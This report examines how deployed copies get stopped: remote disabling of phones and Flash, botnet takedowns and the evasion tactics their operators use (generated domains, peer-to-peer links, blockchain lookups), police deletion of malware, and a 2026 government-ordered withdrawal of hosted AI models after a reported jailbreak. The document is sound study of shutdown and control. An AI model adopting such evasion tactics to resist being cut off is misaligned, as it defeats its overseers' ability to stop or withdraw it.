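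Makers can deliver a command so quickly because their products already check for commands. A phone or an antivirus program regularly contacts its maker's server and installs what it finds there if the signature is valid, often without asking the owner. A maker can decide once for all its copies, whereas each website's owner normally has to request revocation of the site's certificate. The maker's sales records also give it a better idea than most of how many copies it has to stop.

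Some copies miss an update only because they are offline. A Note 7 switched off in a drawer in January 2017 would not have received the disabling update, but it posed little danger there, and the update could reach it once its owner turned it on. Offline copies are a bigger problem when they can do harm without connecting. A built-in expiry date can still stop those copies, unless somebody sets the clock back.

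Owners who block updates can keep a product working for longer, but their copies usually stop receiving security fixes and gradually stop working with other software. Anyone who wanted to keep Flash, for example, soon had to keep an outdated browser as well. Owners can also lose the product through a single oversight, as happened when the Dalian depot restored Flash before turning off the updates.

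Such mistakes are less of a risk for an owner who modifies the product's own software, because the maker can no longer count on controlling it. According to Android Central's *There are still a few idiots left using the Galaxy Note 7*, some people were still using their Note 7s in 2018, well over a year after Samsung's disabling updates. They had skipped updates, "rooted" their phones (taken full control of the operating system) or modified them in other ways, and were discussing the workarounds online. By then Samsung could report only that owners had returned "nearly all" of the phones. A carrier could still refuse to connect a modified phone, but the owner could still charge it and use it over Wi-Fi.

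## What remains after a botnet is cut off from its operators?

Unlike Samsung and Adobe, which wanted their own products to stop working, a botnet's operators want their malware to keep running, and most owners of infected machines don't know it is there. Defenders therefore usually leave the machines alone and cut their connection to the operators. If this succeeds, the machines stop sending spam or attacking websites on command, but the malware stays installed and keeps checking for new commands.

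### How infected machines find their orders

In the simplest botnets, the malware contains the address of a control server, and defenders can ask the hosting company to disconnect that server. Most operators use a domain name instead, because they can quickly point it at a new server. Defenders can then ask the registrar that sold the name, or the registry that runs every name with the same ending, such as .com, to disable it or direct it to a server the defenders control, called a sinkhole.

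Operators can resist a takedown. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) reports that in 2009 defenders seized the domain names of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 infected machines, but its operators bribed a registrar to give names back. The paper also describes the disconnection of McColo, a hosting company that housed control servers for several botnets. Spam fell by about two-thirds, then returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosts. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) lists further defences, including rapidly changing a server's numeric address and keeping spare servers in several regions.

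Some malware computes new domain names every day. The operators run the same calculation, so they know the names in advance and need to register only one. Defenders have to extract the calculation from the malware and block every name. The security firm FireEye tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, a large spam botnet that had lost its servers at McColo. For about two weeks FireEye bought the names before the operators could, but it could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

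Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server to seize. Each machine connects to some of the others and passes orders to them. Andriesse's *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* explains that this makes the networks much harder to take down. Defenders must learn how the machines choose their contacts, then feed them false contacts until the machines can no longer reach the operators.

### Conficker

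Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, according to an estimate quoted in the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. It turned off Windows updates and many antivirus programs, which Microsoft and security companies would normally have used to remove it.

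*A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran) describes how infected machines checked for instructions. Each machine got the date from a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo, and used it to compute 250 domain names. The first version used five domain endings and tried the names every three hours. The second used eight endings and tried a different set of 250 names every two hours. Because all copies of a version made the same calculation, researchers who solved it once could predict which names every machine would try. They might not have this advantage against AI agents that can change their methods.

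Conficker ran a file from one of these addresses only if the operators had signed it with their private key. This kept rival criminals from taking over the botnet by registering an address first. It also meant that defenders who held an address could count the machines that contacted it but could not order them to stop or to delete the malware.

At first, one small company, Support Intelligence, paid to register 500 names a day. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that on 28 January 2009 the company asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN waived its fees, the registries for .com and four other endings began blocking names, and China agreed to block those ending in .cn. Microsoft announced the coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, on 12 February. By then the group had registered every name the machines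 would try over the next ten days.

The operators responded with a new version, which some machines had installed by 5 March. On 10 and 17 March, the defenders accidentally left a domain name unregistered, and more machines upgraded. The Rendon Group estimates that nearly a million of the several million infected computers upgraded in total.

From 1 April, the upgraded machines drew on a new list of 50,000 domain names each day, spread over about 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. ICANN had less than three weeks to reach the registries. Some would not block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a one-day delay can defeat the purpose when the list changes daily. The defenders also had to check for generated names that belonged to real organisations. An earlier list had included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions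 of infected machines were due to contact it on 13 March.

The longer list made the operators' task harder too, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If the defenders overlooked one name, only about 1% of the upgraded machines would try it that day, whereas an older machine tried all 250 names on its list. To reach half of the upgraded machines in a day, the operators would have needed about 69 working names. That is not many for a criminal group to buy, but a single mistake by the defenders mattered much less than before.

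The defenders blocked every domain name on 1 April. A week later the operators still reached the upgraded machines through peer-to-peer links that the new version had added. They installed a spam program and fake antivirus software that charged victims $50 to $100, then had this update remove itself on 3 May. The older machines had no such links, and the operators are not known to have sent them anything after March.

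Members of the working group saw this as their main success and their failure to clean the infected machines as their main defeat. Around seven million systems were still infected in October 2009. Piscitello concluded that blocking names does not scale, because operators can lengthen the list of names by changing their code, while defenders have to recruit more registries. Some countries' registries eventually stopped blocking names for the upgraded version, but the group had to keep blocking names for the older versions as long as machines remained infected with them.

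### Six years of clean-up

The sinkholes kept recording connections from Conficker machines long after the operators had given up. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten saw this as a rare chance to measure how quickly infected machines disappear when nobody is trying to keep them infected. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), they compared 62 countries using records from February 2009 to September 2014.

Like the Torpig researchers, they had to allow for changing internet addresses. A German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so counting addresses over a week would have exaggerated Germany's infections. The researchers used the average number of different addresses per hour, since few connections change address within an hour. This count misses machines that are switched off, but it gives the right rate of decline if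 the share missed stays about the same. They also discarded sudden drops caused by sinkhole failures and excluded India and Malaysia because of severe measurement problems.

Infections in most countries grew, levelled off and then declined. Asghari and colleagues modelled the decline as *H*e^(−γ*t*), where *H* is the peak number of infections, *t* is the number of weeks since the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The full model, which includes the growth phase, closely fitted the data for every country.

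Conficker infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders had begun blocking its domain names. Conficker could infect other computers without orders, so cutting off its operators did not stop it from spreading. It stopped growing mainly because it ran out of vulnerable machines.

The table turns the reported rates into waiting times, assuming that each rate stays constant.

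| Country's rate of decline | Fall per year | Half gone after the peak | 95% gone after the peak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow (γ = 0.005) | 23% | 2.7 years | 11.5 years |
| Median (γ = 0.009) | 37% | 1.5 years | 6.4 years |
| Fast (γ = 0.013) | 50% | 1 year | 4.3 years |

Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected with Conficker after six years. Infections declined fastest in Belarus, despite an above-average peak. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, which most of the infected machines ran. Its victims were therefore less likely than other people to replace or upgrade their computers, so even waiting for infected machines to wear out took longer than sales of new ones would suggest.

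Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed up cleanup. The centres typically collected sinkhole data, passed it to internet providers so that they could warn infected customers, and offered those customers help. Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had centres, including Germany, Japan and Australia, with the rest and found no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of infections. The difference in rates of decline could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.54). Because so few countries had centres, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

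Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent Conficker data to internet providers. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous, so the sinkhole's success may have weakened the case for cleaning up infected machines. Two North American providers that did warn customers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon reinfected.

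Automatic updates probably mattered more. Countries with high rates of software piracy had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates, after adjusting for the use of vulnerable Windows versions. Users of pirated Windows often turn off updates for fear that Microsoft will disable their copy. If that explains the difference, the fear of being shut down remotely kept these users from getting updates that could have protected them from the worm.

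Machines with abandoned Conficker infections also remained vulnerable to new malware. About 15% of the IP addresses in a sinkhole for another botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. Comparing the two lists day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, gave an overlap of 6%.

### Operators who fought back

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords. Its operators controlled it through peer-to-peer links, with generated domain names as a backup. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners disrupted both at once by redirecting the peer-to-peer connections and blocking the domain names. American prosecutors said in July that nearly all of the active machines were no longer under the criminals' control and that clean-up had already reduced infections by 31%. Conficker infections took most of a year to fall that far in a typical country, perhaps because internet providers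 and owners respond faster to malware that is still stealing money.

Within about six weeks, however, criminals were spreading a new version that had dropped the peer-to-peer links and relied on generated domain names. They had to build a new network of infected computers because the defenders still controlled the old one. Asghari and colleagues described the contest as a "tug of war" rather than a definitive takedown. The old infections also remained. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, the sinkhole recorded close to 1.9 million IP addresses, although the number of machines was probably much lower.

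The operators of TrickBot, which stole passwords and helped criminals install ransomware, replaced their servers while Microsoft was still disabling them. Microsoft began in October 2020 under an American court order. It identified 69 core servers and disabled 62, then found 59 replacements and disabled 58. By 18 October it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94%. Yet TrickBot was spreading widely again within months, and in February 2021 the security company Check Point ranked it as the most common malware it detected.

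That 94% is the share of servers removed, not the share of infected machines that lost contact. If a machine has a list of ten servers and one still works, it can collect new orders and a new list. Removing nine-tenths of the servers might therefore leave almost no machines disconnected for long. The action did force the operators to spend time rebuilding in the weeks before the American election, which was one of Microsoft's aims.

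### Which takedowns miss part of the network?

Nadji and colleagues built a system to find domain names that a takedown had overlooked. It starts with the names the defenders seized and uses historical records to find the servers those names pointed to. It then finds other names that led to the same servers and picks out those that known malware contacted or that had a poor reputation. Finally, it runs the botnet's malware in a laboratory and makes its usual control servers appear to be gone. If the malware tries many more addresses in a long run than in a short one, it is probably generating domain names or searching for peers.

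The researchers applied the system to three takedowns led by Microsoft. They used the number of times computers looked up a domain name as a rough measure of how many victims depended on it.

- **Kelihos (2011).** Lookups of the seized names stopped completely, and the researchers judged the action largely successful. But the malware had a peer-to-peer backup, and new versions appeared soon afterwards.
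- **Zeus (2012).** Names with a poor reputation on the botnet's servers received nearly four times as many lookups as the names in the court order. Microsoft had seized more names than the order listed, and it disrupted another defender's sinkhole in the process.
- **3322.org (2012).** Microsoft took over the servers that directed traffic for every address ending in 3322.org, many of which the Nitol botnet used. Suspicious names on the same hosting received about 19 times as many lookups as those it sent to a sinkhole. Some malicious names that Microsoft missed kept working and now had a professionally run lookup service.

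These ratios probably overstate what each takedown missed. Unrelated criminals and legitimate websites can share a server with a botnet, and the system's reputation scores can be wrong. The researchers had no complete list of any botnet's names to check against. Seizing every name connected to the servers would miss less but also cut off more innocent websites.

They also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by taking away domain names alone. Of those 42, 25 had no backup and 17 had a fixed list of extra addresses that defenders could find in advance. The other three generated domain names or used peer-to-peer links. This suggests most botnets of the time were poorly defended, but the prediction was based on the malware then in use, and nobody took down all 45 botnets to test it. Operators could also add a backup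 later. Conficker's operators added peer-to-peer links only after defenders had started blocking its domain names.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Many recent botnets consist of routers, cameras and television boxes, whose owners rarely update them. Criminals use these botnets to flood websites with traffic. When authorities take down a botnet like this, its devices usually remain open to infection, and rival criminals can take them over. In August 2025, American authorities shut down a botnet called Rapper Bot. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that this freed as many as 95,000 devices, that other criminals raced to capture them, and that more than a quarter of them ended up in a botnet called Aisuru.

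The Aisuru botnet emerged in late 2024, and in October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices behind a home network's protection, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Kimwolf lost domain names twice in December. By mid-January 2026, the network company Lumen had blocked traffic to more than 550 of the two botnets' control servers over four months, FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reported. The two still controlled an estimated two million or more Android devices.

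On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). Some of their attacks had reached a record of about 30 terabits per second. The department said the operation was meant to prevent new infections and to "limit or eliminate" further attacks. It did not say how many devices had lost contact with their operators, so it is unknown how completely the botnets were cut off.

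Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that researchers monitoring Aisuru during the seizure saw its operators scramble to restore it, and later saw the botnet searching local networks for more devices to infect. A day after the announcement, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reported that a new botnet was already emerging. KrebsOnSecurity noted that several other botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices.

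Kimwolf was running a new version months after police seized its servers and arrested an alleged operator, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that the new version could look up its control servers through the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Computers around the world hold copies of the blockchain, so no registrar can hand an entry over to the police. Defenders can still block the servers the entry points to, but the operators can then change the entry.

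Spamhaus (2026), which tracks malicious activity on the internet, counted 30% fewer botnet control servers in the first half of 2026, after two periods of growth. The count covers many kinds of malware, so the March operation may have had little to do with the fall. The number of servers can also fall without any change in the number of infected devices. Three million cameras and television boxes would remain infected even if a single server controlled them all, and most would stay vulnerable until their owners updated or replaced them.

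## Can authorities delete malicious code from other people's machines?

Conficker faded slowly, over many years, after it was sinkholed. But whoever controls the server that infected machines contact can also reply to them, and some malware has a built-in command to stop or uninstall itself. Police have sent such commands since 2011, mostly to computers whose owners didn't know about the infection or the clean-up. Police announcements often lead with the number of infected machines found, which can be many times the number cleaned.

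### How police use the malware's own commands

Police can send a command once they take over the address that the infected machines contact, for example by seizing the control server or its domain name. They then wait for the machines to check in. Qakbot, malware that let ransomware gangs into computers, checked in every one to four minutes, and similar malware called Emotet checked in about every fifteen minutes.

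The malware also has to accept the authorities' commands. Coreflood, the first botnet that American authorities stopped this way, was an old one that did not check who sent its commands, while many newer botnets do, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). Conficker had such a check, so defenders could not command it to delete itself. The FBI got past Qakbot's encryption by accessing the operators' computers and obtaining the keys.

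Sending a command to delete malware changes files on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the change. Google could cite its terms of service when it deleted malicious apps from Android phones, but police have no contract with the owner of an infected computer. American law makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and damage includes any impairment of a program or data. A security company that deleted malware uninvited might break that law, so police and companies seek a court order, a warrant or a prosecutor's approval first.

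### Coreflood: an order to stop

On 12 April 2011, American authorities seized five control servers and a set of domain names used by Coreflood, malware that criminals used for bank fraud. A federal court in Connecticut had issued a temporary restraining order in a civil case against 13 unnamed defendants. The order let the government run substitute servers that sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the malware.

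The command stopped Coreflood but left it on the disk, so the malware started again whenever the computer restarted, contacted the substitute server and received the same command. "They didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit," Barry Greene, whose non-profit organisation ran the substitute servers, told Krebs on Security. The caution is understandable, since the known victims included about twenty hospitals and health-care companies, three airports and a police department. One hospital network had Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, the network's staff could investigate and make repairs without rushing to stop a loss of data.

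Check-ins from American machines fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*. The US filing *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) presented this as a reduction of nearly 90% in the botnet's size. But check-ins also fell by more than 75% abroad, where the substitute servers sent no stop command, so most of the American fall probably had causes other than that command. With its servers gone, Coreflood could no longer update itself, and antivirus companies caught up with it. According to the memorandum, the number of check-ins is not the number of machines, because a computer checks in each time it restarts. Also, 22 April was Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off.

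The FBI then asked organisations it could identify for written consent to uninstall the malware. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported harm, according to Krebs on Security (2011). It never asked the court for power to uninstall Coreflood everywhere. An FBI agent said only a "blanket" uninstall would end all the check-ins, but the botnet had already shrunk too much to justify one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. The FBI wanted to close the substitute server because monitoring it took staff time. Closing it would let Coreflood run again on the remaining machines, although the operators still could not reach them through the seized domain names.

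### Retadup: one server, victims on another continent

French police went further in 2019 with Retadup, a worm that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The antivirus company Avast had found a flaw in how the worm communicated with its control server. Anyone who controlled the server could use the flaw to make the worm delete itself without running any new code on victims' computers, which reduced the risk of something going wrong.

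The criminals' server was in the Paris region, so Avast took its plan to the French gendarmerie. A prosecutor approved the plan in July 2019, according to SystemTek's *Avast and French Police Remove Retadup Malware From 850,000 PCs* (2019), and the gendarmes replaced the server with one that sent the worm a self-destruct command. Several thousand infected machines connected to the new server in the first second.

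The Hacker News (2019) reported that the operation disinfected more than 850,000 computers. SecurityWeek gave the same figure as the number of infected computers that Avast had found in a copy of the server's data taken before the clean-up. Probably not all of those machines connected later, so 850,000 is a more reliable estimate of how many computers were infected than of how many were disinfected.

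Most of the computers infected with Retadup were in Latin America, so a French prosecutor's approval led to changes on machines mostly outside France. More than 85% of the victims had no security software other than what came with their computer, and removing Retadup left them no better protected against the next worm.

### A change in American law

Before 2016, a judge in the United States could usually issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district. The Justice Department complained in 2013 that a large botnet might require simultaneous warrants in all 94 federal districts, which it called impossible in practice. A rule that took effect in 2016 lets one judge approve remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts (Congressional Research Service, *Disrupting Botnets*, 2024). Officers normally have 14 days to carry out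 the warrant and must make "reasonable efforts" to notify the computers' owners.

The rule allows officers to search computers and to "seize or copy" information on them, but it does not mention deletion. The FBI's later warrant applications to remove malware called PlugX treated the malware as evidence and as a tool of the crime. On that reading, removing it from a computer counts as seizing it.

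### Emotet: a deletion date set months ahead

In January 2021, police from the United States, Canada and four European countries took over much of Emotet's network. One of the foreign forces replaced the Emotet software on a server abroad with its own file. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update and then used new encryption keys and contacted only servers that the police controlled.

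Police had found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that Emotet had infected at some point since April 2020, including more than 45,000 in the United States. According to an FBI affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), only about 2,000 American computers, or roughly 4%, received the police file between 26 January and 19 February.

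A computer had to be on and trying to contact the right server to get the file. Emotet tried to contact its servers every fifteen minutes, so 24 days should have been long enough to reach most infected machines in regular use. The FBI believed that the 45,000 were still infected, but their owners may already have cleaned or replaced many of them, and some computers may have appeared under several addresses.

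Foreign police had planted the file, but the FBI obtained American warrants "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were working as a joint venture. The February application was for the fourth warrant in about a month.

At first the police version of Emotet only cut the machines off from the criminals. It also contained an uninstaller set to run at 1 pm on 25 April by the computer's own clock, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. Like Flash's expiry date, the uninstaller needed no connection on the day. The three-month wait may have helped administrators, who could use the remaining infections to identify which computers to check for other malware that Emotet had brought in.

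SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported that Emotet was being removed from roughly one million computers. It gave the same figure for the size of the whole botnet, so the number is a poor guide to how many copies the uninstaller removed. Duo reported that researchers at the security company Malwarebytes saw the uninstaller run. According to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), the uninstaller removed the setting that started Emotet automatically and the associated services, but left other files and any other malware in place.

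Emotet came back in November 2021, when criminals used computers infected with TrickBot to spread a new version.

### Qakbot: 700,000 found

A federal judge in California approved the Qakbot warrant on 21 August 2023, and the FBI began the operation four days later. Some infected computers relayed commands to the rest. The FBI took control of these relays and redirected their traffic to its own server, which sent each machine a command to download an uninstaller.

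In its affidavit, released by the US Department of Justice (2023), the FBI said it had identified about 700,000 computers that were actively infected with Qakbot at some time between September 2022 and mid-June 2023. That total is cumulative, and owners would have cleaned or discarded some of those computers before the operation started. When the government announced the operation on 29 August, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the operation had removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers. The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gave the 700,000 figure in its opening lines and said that the malware "is being deleted", but did not say from how many machines. Readers commenting on the Krebs article disagreed about whether the FBI had cleaned 700,000 machines or only found them.

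The final number was probably higher than the 29 August figure, because the warrant allowed 14 days. But Qakbot checked in so often that most computers in daily use would have connected in the first few days.

The operation also seized more than 50 servers and about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from the criminals. The Justice Department declined to say whether anyone had been arrested. By December 2023, criminals were emailing out a new version of Qakbot.

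### PlugX: a worm that its operators had abandoned

Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the PlugX malware for years to steal files, and one version spread by copying itself onto USB drives. By 2023 the hackers had given up the IP address that this version contacted. Sekoia, a French security company, acquired it for $7 that September and began receiving connections from around the world. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, counted connections from about 2.5 million IP addresses in six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. They pointed out that anyone else could have acquired Sekoia's address just as cheaply and reused the botnet.

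The two researchers worked out two ways to remove the worm. One used the worm's own self-delete command, which cleaned the computer but not any infected USB drive. The other sent a small program that could also clean a USB drive if it was plugged in at the time. But this would have meant deleting and moving files on people's drives, which the researchers considered very intrusive. The participating countries mostly chose the simpler self-delete command to limit the risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

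Sekoia did not want to decide for other countries, so it let each government choose which networks to clean. Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in removing them and ten went ahead. The French clean-up began on 18 July 2024. By December, Sekoia had sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, The Hacker News (2024) reported. Those addresses were about 0.2% of the ones seen in the first six months. Sekoia explained that the countries taking part were not the worst affected and that some had approved only particular networks.

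Each address received an average of nearly eleven commands. Several computers may have shared an address, and some may have caught the worm again from a USB drive and needed cleaning again. Sekoia could not reach computers on networks without an internet connection, though USB drives can still infect them.

In the United States, the FBI used the server in France under nine consecutive warrants, the first dated 28 August 2024. It requested each infected machine's IP address and sent the self-delete command only to machines in the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation had deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks by 3 January 2025, when the last warrant expired. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, though the number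 of computers was probably smaller.

Some computers were still infected when the FBI stopped. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, an agent wrote in December that the rate of disinfection was "consistent" and that numerous American computers were still infected. If the FBI had been working through a fixed group of computers, the rate should have dropped after nearly four months. The steady rate suggests that the FBI kept finding more infected computers, either because people rarely used them or because USB drives were still spreading the worm.

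### Machines found and machines cleaned

The table compares the five operations. The last column gives the time between gaining control of the server or its traffic and first deleting the malware.

| Operation | Found infected | Reported as cleaned | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | hundreds of thousands of computers | about 19,000 uninstall commands sent | at least 11 days |
| Retadup, 2019 | over 850,000 computers | over 850,000, probably too high | none |
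| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million computers | about a million, but this was the botnet's size | 3 months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | over 700,000 computers | tens of thousands after four days | none |
| PlugX, ten countries, 2024 | 2.5 million addresses worldwide | commands sent to 5,539 addresses | 10 months |
| PlugX, United States, 2024–25 | at least 45,000 addresses | about 4,258 computers and networks | 11 months |

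Dividing the third column by the second would not give a reliable success rate, because the infected totals cover months of activity and the number of addresses can differ from the number of machines. The two PlugX rows may also overlap.

Legal questions seem to have caused much of the long delay in removing PlugX. Sekoia took one week to build the website through which governments ordered their clean-ups, but each country first had to decide whether its law allowed the deletion. A computer's location could also be uncertain, because some computers connect through another country by VPN or satellite, according to The Record. Governments therefore had to give Sekoia a list of networks that it could safely treat as belonging to their country.

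### Cleaned machines can catch the malware again

Removing malware does not repair the weakness that let it in. Emotet and Qakbot spread mainly through emails that tricked people into opening an attachment or link, and someone who had been tricked once could be tricked again after the malware was removed. In April 2021 the FBI sought a warrant to remove web shells from private companies' Microsoft Exchange email servers (US Department of Justice (2021)). Web shells are small programs that give hackers remote control of a server. Deleting one shuts out a hacker who relies on it, but another hacker can install a new one if the server still has the original flaw.

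Cleaned computers could also still contain other malware that the botnet had installed. The Emotet and Qakbot operations both left ransomware and password-stealing programs in place because the warrants covered only the botnets' own software. If Qakbot had already let a ransomware gang into a company's network, the uninstaller may have come too late to prevent an attack.

Deleting malware doesn't necessarily stop its operators. Emotet's operators returned about ten months after the police seized its servers, and Qakbot's returned in under four. The clean-ups forced them to spend time and money infecting new computers, but they still had their skills and customers. PlugX's operators had already abandoned the worm, but it kept spreading.

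### The objection to altering private computers

Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) argued that because the judge approved the Qakbot warrant four days before the FBI took over the botnet, the FBI probably did not know which computers were infected and had permission to target any machine it could reach. This is partly wrong. The FBI had already identified 700,000 infected computers by their addresses, and the warrant covered only American computers that had Qakbot and were in contact with its servers. Other computers lacked the keys to communicate with those servers. But the judge approved a description of the computers instead of a list, so nobody considered whether any particular one, such as a computer in a hospital, needed special care.

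Owners also had no chance to object, because they learned of the deletion afterwards. For Qakbot, the FBI asked to delay notice for up to 30 days after finishing, arguing that the criminals might otherwise destroy evidence or change their methods. It made a similar argument about PlugX and kept that operation secret until January 2025. The argument is much weaker for PlugX, because the hackers had lost control of the server's address more than a year earlier and French prosecutors had announced their own clean-up in July 2024, before the FBI obtained its first warrant.

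Deleting malicious code remotely can also damage the machines it runs on. The FBI has tried to avoid this by testing its commands first and leaving owners' files alone. According to its affidavit, it examined some infected computers with their owners' consent before it asked in 2023 to disable Snake, a Russian spying program (US Department of Justice). Such tests are reassuring but cannot cover every combination of software, and in 2024 one small faulty update from CrowdStrike badly disrupted hospitals and airlines. The self-delete commands for Retadup and PlugX were less risky because they used functions that the malware already had.

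Asking owners for consent would answer most of these objections, but it achieved little in the Coreflood case. The FBI notified hundreds of organisations whose computers were infected, and after two months it was uninstalling the malware for 24 of them. It told the court that it could not notify every owner, partly because it often could not identify them. Home users are especially hard to identify from an internet address, so the FBI had to rely on their internet providers to pass on the warning.

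## How fast can an AI model be withdrawn when its developer runs it?

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it by making the servers that hold the weights refuse requests. The developer doesn't have to reach anyone else's computer, and a user who wants to keep the model has no copy to hide or modify. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models this way under a US government order, and users lost access within about five hours after the order arrived.

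### From warning to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials it had found a jailbreak, a way around the new model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official said the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take down both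 models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic left the models running, and the government sent a written order.

Times in the table are US Eastern. The time the order arrived comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The times of the two evening notices come from copies on the outage tracker IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). These two times assume that the tracker's clock runs on UTC.

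| Time | Event | Time from the written order |
|---|---|---:|
| 11 June, night | Amazon warns officials | most of a day before |
| 12 June, 13:00 | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes | 4 h 21 min before |
| 12 June, 17:21 | Anthropic receives the written order | – |
| 12 June, 20:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min after |
| 12 June, 21:26 | Amazon's cloud service tells its customers | 4 h 5 min after |
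| 12 June, about 22:00 | Users have lost Fable 5, according to Axios | about 4 h 40 min after |

The exact order in which services stopped is uncertain, because a company can post a notice before or after it makes the change. Anthropic could not complete the withdrawal alone, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude models through their clouds. Amazon wrote in its notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Companies that only passed requests along had no copy of the model to fall back on. Netlify, which runs a gateway to AI models, reported early on Saturday that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

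### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention American users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. American export rules can treat giving a technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

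To comply with the order and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. An internet address or payment card suggests where someone lives, but many people aren't citizens of the country they live in. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The first exemption avoided the problem by naming the organisations it covered. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, to their foreign employees and to its own, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove,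 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Ukraine had taken a similar approach to Starlink dishes in February, when it cut off every dish that wasn't on a list.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the three partner clouds as quickly as possible. The public had been without it for more than 18 days. Negotiation and work to satisfy the government took up almost all of that time.

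### What kept running

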